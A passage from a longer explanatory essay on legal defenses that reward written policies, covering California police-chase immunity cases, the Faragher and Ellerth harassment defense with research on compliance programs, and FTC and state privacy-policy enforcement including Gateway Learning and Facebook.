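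The new paperwork soon led to lawsuits. In February 2015, police in Gardena chased a pickup truck, and an officer bumped its rear to stop it. The truck spun into a streetlight pole, killing a passenger, Mark Gamar. His mother sued. The city had a log showing that 81 of its 92 officers had completed the annual training, but it could find signed certifications from only 64. A lieutenant testified that everyone had signed and that some forms might have gone missing when the department moved.

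Gamar's mother relied on a 2016 appeals ruling, *Morgan v. Beaumont Police Dept.*, which held that an agency qualified only if every officer had certified. The California Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reading in *Ramirez v. City of Gardena* (2018). The statute calls for "a requirement" that all officers certify, and the court reasoned that a requirement can exist even if someone disobeys it.

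The court also worried that a large agency would have little reason to seek immunity if one careless officer could forfeit it. The legislature offers immunity to reward agencies for adopting a policy and training officers on it. For example, suppose each officer independently has a 99.9% chance of having a valid certification on file. An agency with 92 officers would have a complete set about 91% of the time, while an agency with 3,000 would have one only about 5% of the time.

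A strict rule still has some merit, because signatures are easy to collect and an agency could keep officers out of patrol cars until they signed. But under *Morgan*, an agency could lose its immunity because of an officer who had nothing to do with the chase. In Gardena, the officer who bumped the truck had completed the training. A legislature that wanted a stricter condition could require certifications from the officers who took part in the chase, which would be no harder for a large agency to meet than for a small one.

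The state's Commission on Peace Officer Standards and Training (POST) still describes a stricter standard than the court's. Its guidelines, *Vehicle Pursuit* (2022), state that an agency must obtain a signature from every officer to qualify for immunity. An agency that follows this advice will try to get every signature, even though it can miss some and stay immune.

*Ramirez* did not decide how many missing certifications would disqualify an agency from immunity. In *Riley*, about 20% of Alameda County's officers had not certified, and the court still found that the sheriff's office qualified. The office had notified every officer electronically, told commanders to follow up, and produced evidence that they did. The judges saw no sign that the policy was "a mere formality". They did not say whether an agency with a lower certification rate could qualify.

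### What counts as training

Riley also challenged the content of the policy and the training. The statute requires a policy to include factors for deciding how fast to drive. This policy listed 17 factors for deciding whether to start, continue or end a chase, but none specifically for speed. The California Court of Appeal held that deputies would understand that the same factors applied to speed.

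The annual training video had 25 minutes of instruction and gave no maximum speeds. State law lists "speed limits" among the subjects that training must cover, and the deputy who developed the course testified that it did not cover them. The court decided that the phrase meant guidance on choosing a safe speed, which the video gave. It noted that the legislature had dropped the word "absolute" from "absolute speed limits" in the 1993 bill behind the requirement.

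The county's policy is vague enough that an outsider could not describe a plain breach of it. It told deputies to catch lawbreakers "at every opportunity" and to end a chase when the risk was "unreasonable" and outweighed the need for an arrest. Fear of liability does not explain this wording well, since the county would have kept its immunity even if deputies had broken a firmer rule. The sheriff may have wanted deputies to chase more.

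In his *Petition for Review* (2020) to the state Supreme Court, Riley said that the office averaged 164 chases a year from 2012 to 2015, compared with 18 at 22 other agencies in the area. These are one party's figures, and they are not adjusted for agency size. About 23% of the office's chases ended in a collision, compared with about 22% at the other agencies, which suggests that its chases were no more dangerous than theirs. The office had more collisions because it had more chases. The appeals court had declined to consider such statistics or the stricter policies of other agencies. The judges said that if the statute was too weak to achieve its purpose, that was a matter for the legislature.

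A later ruling, *Flores v. City of San Diego* (2022), was stricter about training. A motorcyclist fleeing police crashed and died, and the city claimed immunity based on a training video that ran 25 minutes and 50 seconds. A POST regulation requires at least an hour of chase training a year. The city argued that the regulation covered only police academies, that training to gain immunity was voluntary, and that POST had no power to set a minimum time. The court rejected all three arguments and denied immunity, though the family still had to prove that the city was liable. In the earlier case, Riley had challenged what the training covered but not how long it was. Alameda County's video also included two case studies, with a ten-minute discussion after each.

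A court can easily check a one-hour minimum, unlike a requirement that training be adequate, but the minimum only measures time. San Diego's computer system let officers click "I agree" before watching the video, so its records could not show who had watched it. The POST regulation allows a shorter course if officers pass a test on what they learned, and passing a test is better evidence that they know the policy than time spent in training.

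### When following a car counts as a chase

The most recent dispute is about an agency's power to define its own immunity. In 2017, a Pleasanton officer followed a teenage driver without using lights or a siren. The driver, who distrusted the police and wanted to avoid the officer, ran a red light and injured Melanie Gilliland. Section 17004.7 also applies when a suspect only believes that the police are chasing him. But the city's policy defined a pursuit as one involving a suspect "attempting to avoid arrest", and there was evidence that the driver did not think he was facing arrest.

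The trial court ruled for the city, but an appeals court reversed that ruling in November 2025, the local news site DanvilleSanRamon reported. The appeals court held that the city policy's definition of a chase determines both whether one took place and whether the driver believed one was under way. The California Supreme Court agreed in March 2026 to review the decision.

Sherman, whose firm wrote a brief for two associations of local governments in the case, set out both sides before the appeals court ruled. Supporters of broad immunity say it encourages agencies to adopt policies and train their officers. Opponents say protecting an agency even when a chase falls outside its safety rules encourages the dangerous driving the statute was meant to prevent.

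The appeals court's reading would give agencies a new reason to revise their policies, because a city could widen its own immunity by defining "pursuit" to include following a car with the police lights and siren off. The safety rules would then cover more driving, but the city would keep its immunity even if officers broke them.

Other reform proposals would not change the immunity. Fox LA's *California police chase dangers draw calls for policy changes, public alert system* describes Tonya Davis Keyes's plan to send phone alerts to people within five miles of a chase. Her husband died in 2022 when a driver fleeing Los Angeles police hit his car. The plan has not gained much support.

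### More chases, fewer crashes per chase

California's figures do not show the decrease in chases that the legislature wanted. The table compares 2004, the year before the amendment passed, with 2023. The 2004 figures are California Highway Patrol statistics quoted by the campaign site Kristie's Law, and the 2023 figures come from the Highway Patrol itself. The percentages and rates are calculated from those counts.

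| | 2004 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported chases | 6,913 | 13,627 |
| Chases ending in a crash | 1,848 (27%) | 2,593 (19%) |
| Chases with a death | 26 | 32 |
| Chases with a death, per 1,000 | 3.8 | 2.3 |

Reported chases almost doubled, while the share ending in a crash fell by more than a quarter. Chases killed 43 people in 2023, 13 of them bystanders, and injured 1,509. The death toll is close to the 46 in the legislature's findings for 2003, although a news story on the Kristie's Law site gives 51 for that year.

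Better training could have made each chase safer, but so could many other changes over 19 years, such as more use of helicopters. The amendment also changed the reporting rules, giving agencies a 30-day deadline and a more detailed form. If agencies began to report more of their short, uneventful chases, the reported total would rise and the crash rate would fall even if officers drove as before. This could have a large effect on the rate, because about three-quarters of the chases in 2023 lasted five minutes or less.

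The crash rate was 19.0% in both 2022 and 2023, so the California Highway Patrol's comparison of those years doesn't support its argument that air support, supervision and training are making chases safer. More encouragingly, police called off 30% of the chases in 2023, but it is unclear from this figure whether they stop more often than they would without the law.

In 2021, Washington State prohibited chases for property crimes and misdemeanors other than drunk driving, whatever a department's own policy said. *Common Sense Limits On Vehicular Pursuits Are Saving Lives* counted three deaths from chases after the change. That is too few to measure the law's effect, and the count comes from a page campaigning for the limits. Even a large drop in deaths would support minimum legal restrictions on chases rather than immunity for agencies that adopt a policy.

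None of this evidence isolates the effect of California's immunity. A study could compare chase and crash rates in California with those in states without such an immunity, before and after 1987 and again around 2007. Another could compare California agencies before and after *Flores*. Agencies that had been training officers for less than an hour learned from that case that they were exposed to lawsuits, while agencies that already met the minimum were unaffected. If the first group then lengthened its training and its chases became rarer or safer relative to the second group's, that would be good evidence that the immunity's conditions change what officers do.

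## Anti-harassment policies as an employer's defense

An American employer has to do more to defend itself against a sexual harassment suit than a California police agency does to gain immunity for its car chases. The employer has to show that it took reasonable care to prevent and stop harassment, and a written policy is usually its first piece of evidence. It also has to show that the employee unreasonably failed to use the help it offered.

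The Supreme Court created this defense on June 26, 1998, in two cases under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against discrimination at work. In one of them, *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton*, Beth Ann Faragher sued the Florida city where she had worked as an ocean lifeguard during college. Two of her supervisors repeatedly touched female lifeguards and made lewd remarks. One told her, "Date me or clean the toilets for a year." The city had adopted a sexual harassment policy in 1986 but never distributed it to the lifeguards, and the supervisors did not know about it either.

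The Court held that an employer is liable when a supervisor's harassment creates a hostile working environment, even if the employer itself was not careless. The employer can raise a defense only if the harassment did not lead to a "tangible employment action", such as firing, demotion or an undesirable reassignment. It then has to prove two things:

- It took reasonable care to prevent harassment and to correct it promptly.
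- The employee unreasonably failed to use the employer's safeguards or to avoid harm in some other way.

An employer does not always need a written policy with a complaint procedure to meet the first part of the defense, since a small employer might manage informally. To meet the second part, it is normally enough to show that the employee unreasonably failed to use a complaint procedure.

Boca Raton lost because it had not distributed its policy or kept track of its supervisors' conduct, and because the policy did not assure lifeguards that they could complain without going through those supervisors. Justice Thomas, dissenting, thought the city should have a chance to show that complaints could have reached someone higher up. The city's handbook directed grievances to the personnel director, who had acted quickly when a former lifeguard wrote to him. A policy like Boca Raton's might have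 been enough under California's original police chase law, which did not require an agency to put its policy into practice.

The defense gives employers little reason to prohibit harassment in vague terms. The prohibition applies to employees, and an employer does not automatically lose the defense when a supervisor breaks it. An employer has more reason to be vague about its own duties, such as how quickly it will investigate a complaint.

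### How an unused procedure can defeat a claim

The second case, *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*, shows how the defense could work against an employee who never complained. Kimberly Ellerth worked in a two-person office in Chicago. She alleged that Slowik, her supervisor's manager in New York, had commented on her breasts, warned that he could make her life "very hard or very easy at Burlington", and rubbed her knee during a promotion interview. She got the promotion, but quit in 1994 and sued. She knew Burlington had a policy against sexual harassment, but told nobody in authority. She kept it from her immediate supervisor because he would have had a duty to report it.

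The Supreme Court did not decide whether Burlington's defense succeeded. It sent the case back so that the company could try to prove it. Suppose that a court believed everything Ellerth said:

1. The court would first ask whether the harassment was severe or pervasive enough to violate Title VII. The trial judge had thought so.
2. Slowik had authority over Ellerth, so Burlington would be liable unless it had a defense.
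3. Slowik never carried out his threats, so Burlington could raise the defense.
4. Burlington would try to show that it had distributed a sensible policy and let employees complain to someone other than the harasser. Because Ellerth never complained, there would be no slow or careless investigation to count against it.
5. Burlington would point out that she knew about the policy and did not use it. Unless she had a good reason, such as evidence that the company punished people who complained, this would normally complete the defense.

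Ellerth would then lose, even though the court believed her. But if Slowik had demoted her for rejecting him, Burlington could not have used the defense, however good its policy was.

Suppose Ellerth had complained immediately and Burlington had fired Slowik the next day. On a literal reading of the Court's test, the company would still be liable if the harassment was already severe enough to be unlawful, because it could not show that she had failed to use its procedure. It would be in a better legal position if she had stayed silent. Employers still have some reason to encourage early complaints, which let them stop harassment before it becomes unlawful.

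According to *Idle Rights* (2005), Ellerth confided in her husband and parents, told colleagues and clients, and once told Slowik directly that his comments were inappropriate. Many harassed women cope in such ways without filing a complaint, and they may have good reason. *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs* (Dobbin and Kalev, 2019) cites a survey of federal workers in which 66% of the women who filed complaints faced retaliation. Whether the defense is fair therefore depends heavily on how readily judges accept fear of retaliation as a reasonable excuse for not complaining.

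### How a company's procedures become the legal standard

The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that employers influence the legal standards courts apply to them, a process she called *legal endogeneity*. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) describes how it works. Civil rights laws prohibit discrimination but don't specify which procedures an employer must have. Employers respond by setting up equal opportunity offices, grievance procedures and written policies to signal that they take the law seriously. Their lawyers advise them that these measures offer protection in court.

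Once most large employers have the same procedures, having them looks like normal, responsible management. Employers' lawyers present the procedures in court as evidence of good faith. Most federal judges have led organizations or represented large ones, and they begin to accept the procedures as evidence that an employer did not discriminate. Obasogie and Newman describe a similar circular process with police policies, and scholars have also applied the theory to corporate privacy offices.

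The danger is symbolic compliance. Krieger and colleagues describe companies that create equal opportunity offices without giving them authority to change discriminatory practices, and companies that don't notice when managers use disciplinary procedures to cover up discrimination. A company can do either without intending to deceive a court.

The timing of the 1998 decisions partly supports Edelman's theory. By then, 95% of companies already had harassment grievance procedures and 74% had training, as Dobbin and Kalev report, so the Court was rewarding something most employers already did. But the Court may have been following the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, as much as the companies. The *Faragher* opinion notes that the EEOC had urged employers since 1980 to tell employees about their rights. In 1990, the agency also called for complaint procedures.

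### Testing the theory on court opinions

Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, in *When organizations rule* (2011), tested the theory on 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They recorded whether the judge mentioned a structure such as a grievance procedure, whether the judge treated it as relevant to whether the employer had discriminated, and whether the judge *deferred* to it. A judge deferred by inferring from the structure that the employer had not discriminated, without examining whether the structure was adequate or effective.

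A judge can mention a company's grievance procedure without deferring to it. The judge defers if she concludes from the procedure's existence that the company probably treated a worker fairly, without asking whether the procedure ever helps anyone.

Judges treated these structures as relevant, and deferred to them, more often over time. They deferred less often in harassment cases than in cases about whether an employer had intentionally treated someone worse. Edelman and colleagues had expected more deference where judges could not observe the crucial fact directly, and an employer's intent is hard to observe.

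In their 2015 follow-up, Krieger and colleagues found that employers were much more likely to win when judges deferred to their policies. The difference was largest for liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favor employees more. This does not prove that deference changed the outcome, because a judge who already thinks a case is weak may cite the policy as one more reason to reject it. Krieger and colleagues suggest that judges use the policy as a mental shortcut, which is plausible but hard to confirm from a written opinion.

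The method has other limits. It covers only disputes that reached a written opinion. The coding shows whether a judge examined a procedure, not whether the procedure worked, and some judges may have skipped the question because the employee's lawyer never raised it. Employers also had more of these procedures by the 1990s, which gave judges more opportunities to defer. Because the sample ends about 18 months after *Faragher* and *Ellerth*, it shows little about how courts have applied the new defense.

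Amlong gives a more favorable account of the defense in *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton*, a retrospective on its first seven years. He called the *Faragher* decision a victory for plaintiffs and argued that the defense had become a test that depended closely on the facts and imposed liability fairly. The wording of the defense, which requires employers to prove reasonable care, and Boca Raton's defeat both lend this view some support. Both accounts could be right if judges scrutinize policies more closely when the law requires it.

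### The EEOC withdraws its guidance

Detailed guidance from the EEOC could help judges distinguish an adequate procedure from a symbolic one. The agency issued such guidance in 2024 but withdrew all of it by a 2–1 vote on January 22, 2026. According to FordHarrison's *EEOC Rescinds 2024 Enforcement Guidance on Harassment in the Workplace, What's Next?*, a Texas federal court had already struck down parts of it in May 2025 because they defined "sex" more broadly than Title VII does.

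According to CWC's *EEOC Rescinds Guidance On Workplace Harassment* (2026), the agency's chair, Andrea Lucas, supported the withdrawal because, she said, the parts on sexual orientation and gender identity went further than the Supreme Court had, and the agency has no authority to issue substantive rules under Title VII. Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against the withdrawal, said the agency could have removed only the disputed parts. Michigan Public (2026) quotes her as saying that the agency was "throwing out the baby with the bathwater" without asking for public comment.

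Employers' duties under Title VII have not changed, and the EEOC cannot repeal a defense that the Supreme Court created. Lucas said that the agency would not tolerate unlawful harassment. But BlueHive's *EEOC Rescinds 2024 Workplace Harassment Guidance* reports that the 2024 document had replaced older guidance, including a 1999 version. Employers and judges now have less official advice on what "reasonable care" means. If Edelman's theory is right, companies' own habits will have more influence on its meaning.

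### Did the programs reduce harassment?

Surveys of federal workers, cited by Dobbin and Kalev, give an early reason to doubt that training and grievance procedures reduce harassment. In 1980, hardly any federal workers had received harassment training or had a procedure for complaints. By 1987, three-quarters had completed training, and by 1994, four-fifths knew how to file a grievance. Yet the share of women who said they had experienced at least one of six specific forms of harassment in the previous two years was 42% in both 1980 and 1987, and 44% in 1994. The surveys had no comparison group, so harassment might have risen without the programs.

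Harassment is hard to measure. Training can increase complaints by helping people recognize it, and employees may deny it in surveys where it is rampant. Dobbin and Kalev therefore used an indirect measure, the share of managers who were women. Harassment often causes women to quit, so a program that reduces it should help a company keep women who are managers or could become managers.

In a 2002 survey, they asked 805 private employers when they had introduced various programs, and matched the answers to the EEOC's annual workforce data for 1971 to 2002. They estimated how the share of women in management changed within each workplace after it adopted a program. Their model adjusted for other personnel policies, the makeup of the workforce, and trends in the employer's state and industry.

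| New program | Average result | Results by share of managers who were women |
|---|---|---|
| Grievance procedure | Fewer Asian-American women managers; no clear change for other groups | Fewer black, Hispanic and Asian-American women managers where women held under 6.7% of management jobs |
| Training for managers | More white, black and Asian-American women managers | About 16% more white women managers where women held under 6.7% of management jobs; 14 to 16% more black, Hispanic and Asian-American women managers where they held over 37.5% |
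| Training for all employees | Fewer white women managers | Fewer white women managers where women held the most management jobs |

These percentages are relative. If white women held 5% of management jobs at a company, a 16% increase would bring them to 5.8%.

Dobbin and Kalev think grievance procedures backfire because they expose women to retaliation and rarely lead to the harasser's removal. They suggest that women managers improve matters by taking complaints more seriously, but that men may resist once women, especially white women, hold many management jobs. Training managers did not make grievance procedures work better.

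This evidence is suggestive, but the share of women in management depends on much besides harassment. That measure also leaves out most working women, and a program could protect lifeguards like Faragher without affecting who gets promoted. A company might have introduced a grievance procedure after a scandal that was already driving women away, and the procedure would then look harmful even if it helped. With three programs, four groups of women and four levels of women in management, there are 48 estimates, and two or three could appear statistically significant by chance. Dobbin and Kalev derived their main predictions from earlier research, however, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the broad pattern.

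The study also does not measure the effect of the legal defense. The Court made the defense available to employers nationwide all at once, when nearly all the companies already had grievance procedures, so there is no obvious comparison group.

### What the more successful programs had in common

Training for managers taught them to notice signs of harassment and intervene, while training for employees usually listed forbidden acts and punishments and treated the audience as potential offenders. In earlier experiments, some of the men most inclined to harass scored worse after that kind of employee training. Dobbin and Kalev also found that diversity training for managers did not have the same benefits as harassment training, which counts against the idea that any program helps by showing that the company values women.

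One recommendation is to offer all employees bystander training, which teaches people to step in when they see a problem. Four months after one Army program, trainees were more likely to report having intervened to stop sexual assault or stalking. These reports measure conduct more directly than a test of whether people know the policy, although the trainees were describing their own behavior.

Accountability for results also seems to matter. Krieger and colleagues cite research on federal contractors that agreed to goals and timetables for hiring or promoting women and minorities. These agreements increased the number of women and minority managers, while diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programs did little. Contractors could be held to account for missing a numerical goal, whereas a company can hold training every year without changing anything.

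Leadership may also matter. In a military study that Dobbin and Kalev cite, women who thought their unit's leaders made an honest effort to stop harassment reported less of it. But the cause could run the other way, because women who experience less harassment may think better of their leaders.

*Harassment, Workplace Culture, and the Power and Limits of Law* argues that employers usually choose their policies and training with legal liability in mind and overlook how those choices shape workplace culture. Courts could give employers a reason to pay more attention to results. When an employer claims to have taken reasonable care, a judge could ask how many complaints it received, what happened to the harassers, and whether the people who complained still work there.

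## Privacy policies and privacy programs

While a harassment policy can help an employer win a lawsuit, a privacy policy is more likely to get a company into trouble, because it contains promises to customers about their data. When American companies began collecting data online in the 1990s, no general federal privacy law governed what they could do with it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, partly filled this gap using Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company promises not to sell its customers' data and then sells it, the agency can treat that as deception.

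Companies can be liable under Section 5 of the FTC Act for breaking their own privacy policies, although Congress wrote Section 5 long before such policies existed. Ohio and Tennessee have since rewarded companies that write and follow a security or privacy program by giving them a legal defense.

### When a broken promise is deception

In a 1983 policy statement, the FTC set out what it has to show to prove deception. The company must have said, omitted or done something likely to mislead customers acting reasonably. The misleading point must also be material, meaning likely to affect customers' choices. The agency presumes that express claims are material, and it does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

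Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading products, was an early target. According to the FTC, the company had promised on its website since 2000 that it would not sell, rent or lend personal information without the customer's explicit consent. It also promised not to give anyone information about children under 13 "for any purpose whatsoever". In April 2003, it began renting customers' names, addresses and phone numbers to marketers, along with the age ranges and gender of their children.

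Gateway's promises were exact, so the breach was easy to describe. In its complaint, the FTC (2004) also quoted a vaguer line from the same policy, which said that Gateway treated information with "discretion, care and respect". If the policy had contained only that line, the agency would have found it much harder to argue that renting out a mailing list violated the policy.

Gateway settled in July 2004 without admitting a violation and gave up $4,608, its earnings from the rentals. Taking only the earnings is a weak deterrent, since a company that might not get caught can still expect to profit. The order that came with the settlement mattered more, because the FTC can seek civil penalties from a company that breaks an order, while it generally cannot fine one for a first violation of Section 5.

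### Changing the policy after collecting the data

In June 2003, two months after the rentals began, Gateway revised its policy to say that "from time to time" it would provide personal information to "reputable companies". Gateway then applied the new policy to customers who had signed up under the old one. It did not contact them, although the old policy had promised them a chance to opt out if the rules changed.

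The FTC treated the broken promises and the missing notice as deception, and the retroactive change as an unfair practice. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. In its analysis of the settlement, the FTC (2004) cited unwanted direct mail as one such injury. A parent who entered a child's age in 2001 could not have avoided a policy that Gateway wrote in 2003.

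"You can change the rules but not after the game has been played," said Howard Beales, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau. The final order (FTC, 2004) required Gateway to get express consent to share data collected before June 20, 2003, the day it posted the new policy.

Gateway started breaking its promise before rewriting it, which is strong evidence of strategic loosening. New York's police department may have softened its rule on bystanders because the old one was unworkable, but Gateway had no reason to change its promise other than the money it was making by breaking it.

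The FTC returned to the case in 2024, when AI developers were looking for training data. It warned that these companies had a conflict of interest, because the easiest source of data was often their own users, to whom they had already made privacy promises. It said a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it starts using customer data for AI training and discloses this only through a quiet, retroactive change to its terms. It added that users who want to leave may find it hard to switch to another service.

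The warning applied existing law. The agency had used the same theory a year earlier against 1Health, a genetic testing company, alleging that the company had retroactively expanded the kinds of companies with which it could share customers' data. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that 1Health settled and agreed to tell its contract laboratories to destroy DNA samples they had stored for more than 180 days.

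A company can still loosen its policy for the future. Suppose a photo-storage service promised in 2020 to use customers' pictures only for storage, and in 2026 it decides to train an AI model. It can announce new terms for pictures that customers upload from then on, but it has to ask permission to use the older ones. It also has to keep the two collections apart, which costs money.

A competitor whose 2020 policy said it "may use your content to improve our services" has a better chance of arguing that it can train on everything. The limit on retroactive changes therefore protects customers who received a strong promise, but it also gives lawyers a reason to leave such promises out of the next policy.

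### How vague are privacy policies?

Customers rarely read privacy policies. Bradley points out in *Privacy Policy Indeterminacy* that the people who most often interpret them are company employees deciding whether the policy allows a new use of data. He argues that a policy constrains the company only if it is clear enough to protect customers even when read in the company's favor. This is a stricter version of asking whether an outsider could describe a plain breach, because it assumes the reader wants to find no breach.

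Reidenberg, Bhatia and colleagues (2016), in *Ambiguity in Privacy Policies and the Impact of Regulation*, developed a way to score vagueness. Their approach starts from a theory of which terms make a policy vague. Related work on privacy policies sorts such terms into four groups:

- conditions, such as "as necessary", which make an action depend on an unclear trigger
- generalizations, such as "typically", which leave the circumstances open
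- modal words, such as "may", which leave it unclear whether something will happen
- vague quantities, such as "some" or "certain"

A privacy policy could use four vague terms in one sentence: "As necessary, we may share some information with companies that typically help us." A customer would learn almost nothing from it about what the company will do.

Reidenberg and colleagues used software to rate the relative vagueness of a set of policies, and compared the ratings with two benchmarks to test whether notices that the government requires are less ambiguous than those the market produces. Such a score is better suited to this kind of comparison than to judging a single policy, because a sentence like "We may give your address to the courier" contains a modal word but is clear enough. "We sell everything we know about you to anyone who pays" would count as very clear, so a mandatory notice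 can improve the wording without improving how anyone's data is treated.

A legal duty to be clear does not guarantee clarity. *Fighting the Fog* (Chen, Fang and colleagues) examined privacy policies written under the California Consumer Privacy Act, which requires businesses to disclose their data practices. It found that businesses interpreted the law's definitions differently, partly because the law was vague, and that these differences affected how well consumers understood what a business did with their data. A standard form with fixed categories would leave less room for differing interpretations than a general instruction to disclose.

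Voluntary standards do not seem to have done better. In *Self-Regulation and Competition in Privacy Policies*, Marotta-Wurgler (2016) studied 249 policies to see whether companies reassured customers by following guidelines from outside organizations. Only 27% claimed to comply with a specific guideline, and those that did were generally inconsistent with its requirements. Such a claim could itself be deceptive, so the companies were taking on some legal risk, perhaps because they assumed nobody would check their policies against the guidelines.

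*Privacy Policies over Time*, by Amos and colleagues (2021), used archived web pages to assemble more than a million policies from over two decades. The policies had roughly doubled in length and become harder to read. The added length does not necessarily make them vaguer, since some newer laws require companies to disclose more. But the policies also consistently failed to disclose common tracking technologies, which is harder to excuse than their length.

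*Actions Speak Louder than Words*, by Andow and colleagues (2020), tracked the personal data that nearly 14,000 mobile apps sent out and checked it against each app's privacy policy. Up to 42% of the apps either failed to disclose some of these transfers or described them incorrectly. Automated tools sometimes misread policies, so a mismatch is a reason to investigate an app rather than proof that its maker broke the law.

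Measurements like these reflect what companies do more closely than any study of policy wording, but a vague policy is hard to contradict. The sentence "we may share your information with third parties" is consistent with almost any transfer of data. If every developer copied it, the share of apps contradicting their policies would fall sharply, even if the apps kept sending out the same data.

### Two state defenses

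After hackers steal customer data, the customers may sue the company for failing to protect it. Ohio's 2018 law, the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, gives the company a defense if it created, maintained and complied with a written cybersecurity program that reasonably conforms to a recognized outside standard. Tennessee's general privacy law, the Tennessee General Assembly's *SB0073* (2023), uses the same three verbs and took effect in July 2025.

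| | Ohio | Tennessee |
|---|---|---|
| What the company must write and follow | A cybersecurity program | A privacy policy that gives people the rights in the state's privacy law |
| Outside standard | A listed security framework, or a listed federal law that already applies to the company | A federal privacy framework "or other documented policies, standards, and procedures" |
| Time to adapt when the standard changes | One year | Two years |
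| What the defense covers | Tort claims that poor security led to a data breach | Violations of the state's privacy law |
| Who would otherwise bring the case | People affected by the breach | The state attorney general only |

The Ohio State Bar Association warns companies that to get legal protection, they must have been complying with their program at the time of the data breach, not just keeping it on file. A California police agency, by contrast, keeps its immunity for car chases even if its officers ignore its policy.

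Requiring companies to follow their own programs brings back the incentive to write them vaguely. Suppose a retailer's program tells staff to install critical security updates within 14 days. Hackers break in through a server that has been missing one of these updates for 30 days, and customers sue. Because the retailer broke its own program, it could lose the defense. If the program had said "promptly, according to risk" instead, the retailer could argue that 30 days was prompt enough.

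Ohio's outside standards are supposed to prevent this, but they differ in how much they leave open. Under one of the listed documents, Special Publication 800-53 from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an organization must install security updates within a period it sets itself. The payment card industry's standard sets a limit of one month for critical updates. A company relying on that standard cannot give itself more time, but it has a reason not to commit to a shorter deadline.

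The statute also lets companies scale their programs to their size and resources, the sensitivity of the data and the cost of security tools. This is reasonable, because a small dentist's office does not need a bank's security team. But as the bar association notes, the law does not specify how a company can prove that its program "reasonably conforms" to a framework. The company would have to persuade a court of this after a breach that the program failed to prevent.

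Tennessee's standard is looser still. The words "other documented policies, standards, and procedures" might let a company write a policy that conforms to its own documents. The next clause makes this reading less plausible, because it requires companies to keep up with revisions to the NIST framework "or comparable privacy framework". A court could conclude that the other documents must be comparable too. Lawyers writing for Privacy World call the elements of the defense uncertain.

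To qualify for the defense under the Tennessee law, a company must have a policy that provides the substantive rights the law gives consumers, and it must comply with that policy. A company that refuses to honor one of those rights has therefore broken its policy and should lose the defense. The defense is more useful against other charges, such as failing to assess the risks of targeted advertising and document the results, as the law requires. A company that forgot one assessment but otherwise followed a good privacy program might avoid a penalty.

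It could also have avoided a lawsuit by fixing the violation. The attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, and cannot sue if the company does so and promises in writing not to repeat it. Companies that continue the violation face penalties of up to $7,500 per violation, but consumers cannot sue under the law. Privacy World's lawyers think the defense might work even for a company that missed the 60-day deadline. Because the law already protects companies in these other ways, the defense probably gives most of them only a small additional reason to improve their programs.

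Ohio's defense could have more effect, since a large breach can bring suits from many customers at once, but this is hard to test. Comparing breaches at companies in Ohio and in neighboring states would not isolate the effect, because businesses anywhere can use the defense if the claim is under Ohio law or in an Ohio court. A better study would compare companies by how many of their customers live in Ohio, before and after 2018. It would also need to count breaches in a way that does not depend on companies' willingness to report them.

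### Facebook's first privacy program

The FTC has also ordered companies, including Facebook, to set up privacy programs. In 2012, the FTC charged Facebook with eight privacy violations, including deceptive claims about how much control users had over their data. The settlement order prohibited the company from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required it to maintain a reasonable privacy program and have an outside assessor review it. The first report was due in April 2013 and others in 2015 and 2017, according to EPIC, a privacy advocacy group that sued for the records.

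Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC. In its report on the two years to February 2017, PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness", the Daily Herald reported.

Those two years included one of Facebook's best-known privacy failures. In 2014, an app called "thisisyourdigitallife" had collected data about its users and their Facebook friends. The developer sold the data to Cambridge Analytica, a British political consulting firm. Up to 87 million users were affected. Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018) notes that Facebook learned of the sale in late 2015, well before the audit period ended.

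PwC wrote that it had tested the privacy controls Facebook put in place to meet the order. Such a test can show that the controls worked as designed without showing that they covered the right dangers. The meat plants with incomplete hazard analyses had a similar weakness. But the public copy of the 54-page report is so heavily redacted that outsiders cannot tell whether PwC examined Facebook's handling of app developers. William Kovacic, a former FTC commissioner, told the newspaper that the country had been trying to do privacy oversight "on the cheap".

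The FTC (2019) later alleged that the program had serious gaps in this area. Facebook generally gave developers access to user data without screening them, requiring only that they agree to its terms. It enforced those terms inconsistently, often depending on whether it benefited financially from the developer. The rules for developers were fairly strict on paper, but Facebook loosened them in practice, so comparing dated versions would not have revealed the change.

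The agency also alleged that Facebook removed a privacy warning four months after the order became final. The company had added the warning to its main privacy settings page in May 2012, saying that friends' apps could receive a user's information. The sharing continued after the warning was removed. In April 2014, Facebook announced that it would stop letting developers collect data about users' friends, but the FTC alleged that some sharing went on until at least June 2018.

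In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, which called it the largest privacy penalty ever imposed on a company. The penalty was about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue. The commissioners approved the settlement by three votes to two.

If the FTC's allegations are right, Facebook's case shows that a company can have a mandated privacy program, pass its outside reviews and still break the promises the program was supposed to protect. The reviews may even have done some harm by giving regulators a reason not to look more closely. This doesn't prove that the 2012 program was useless, because nobody knows how Facebook would have behaved without it.

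### A more independent assessor

The new order, which a court approved in 2020, changed how the outside reviews work. The assessor must gather facts and run tests independently and may not rely primarily on what managers say. The FTC can approve or remove the assessor, and Facebook may not mislead the assessor. The company must also review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before launch and document its decisions. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, must certify every quarter that the company is complying with the program, and he can face civil and criminal penalties if a certification is false.

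The new assessor was more critical than PwC had been. The FTC's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Proposed Changes to the 2020 Privacy Order* reports that the assessor identified "several gaps and weaknesses" in the program of the company, by then renamed Meta. The assessor probably found more problems because it was more independent, though the program may have become worse. Meta has disputed for years what should happen next.

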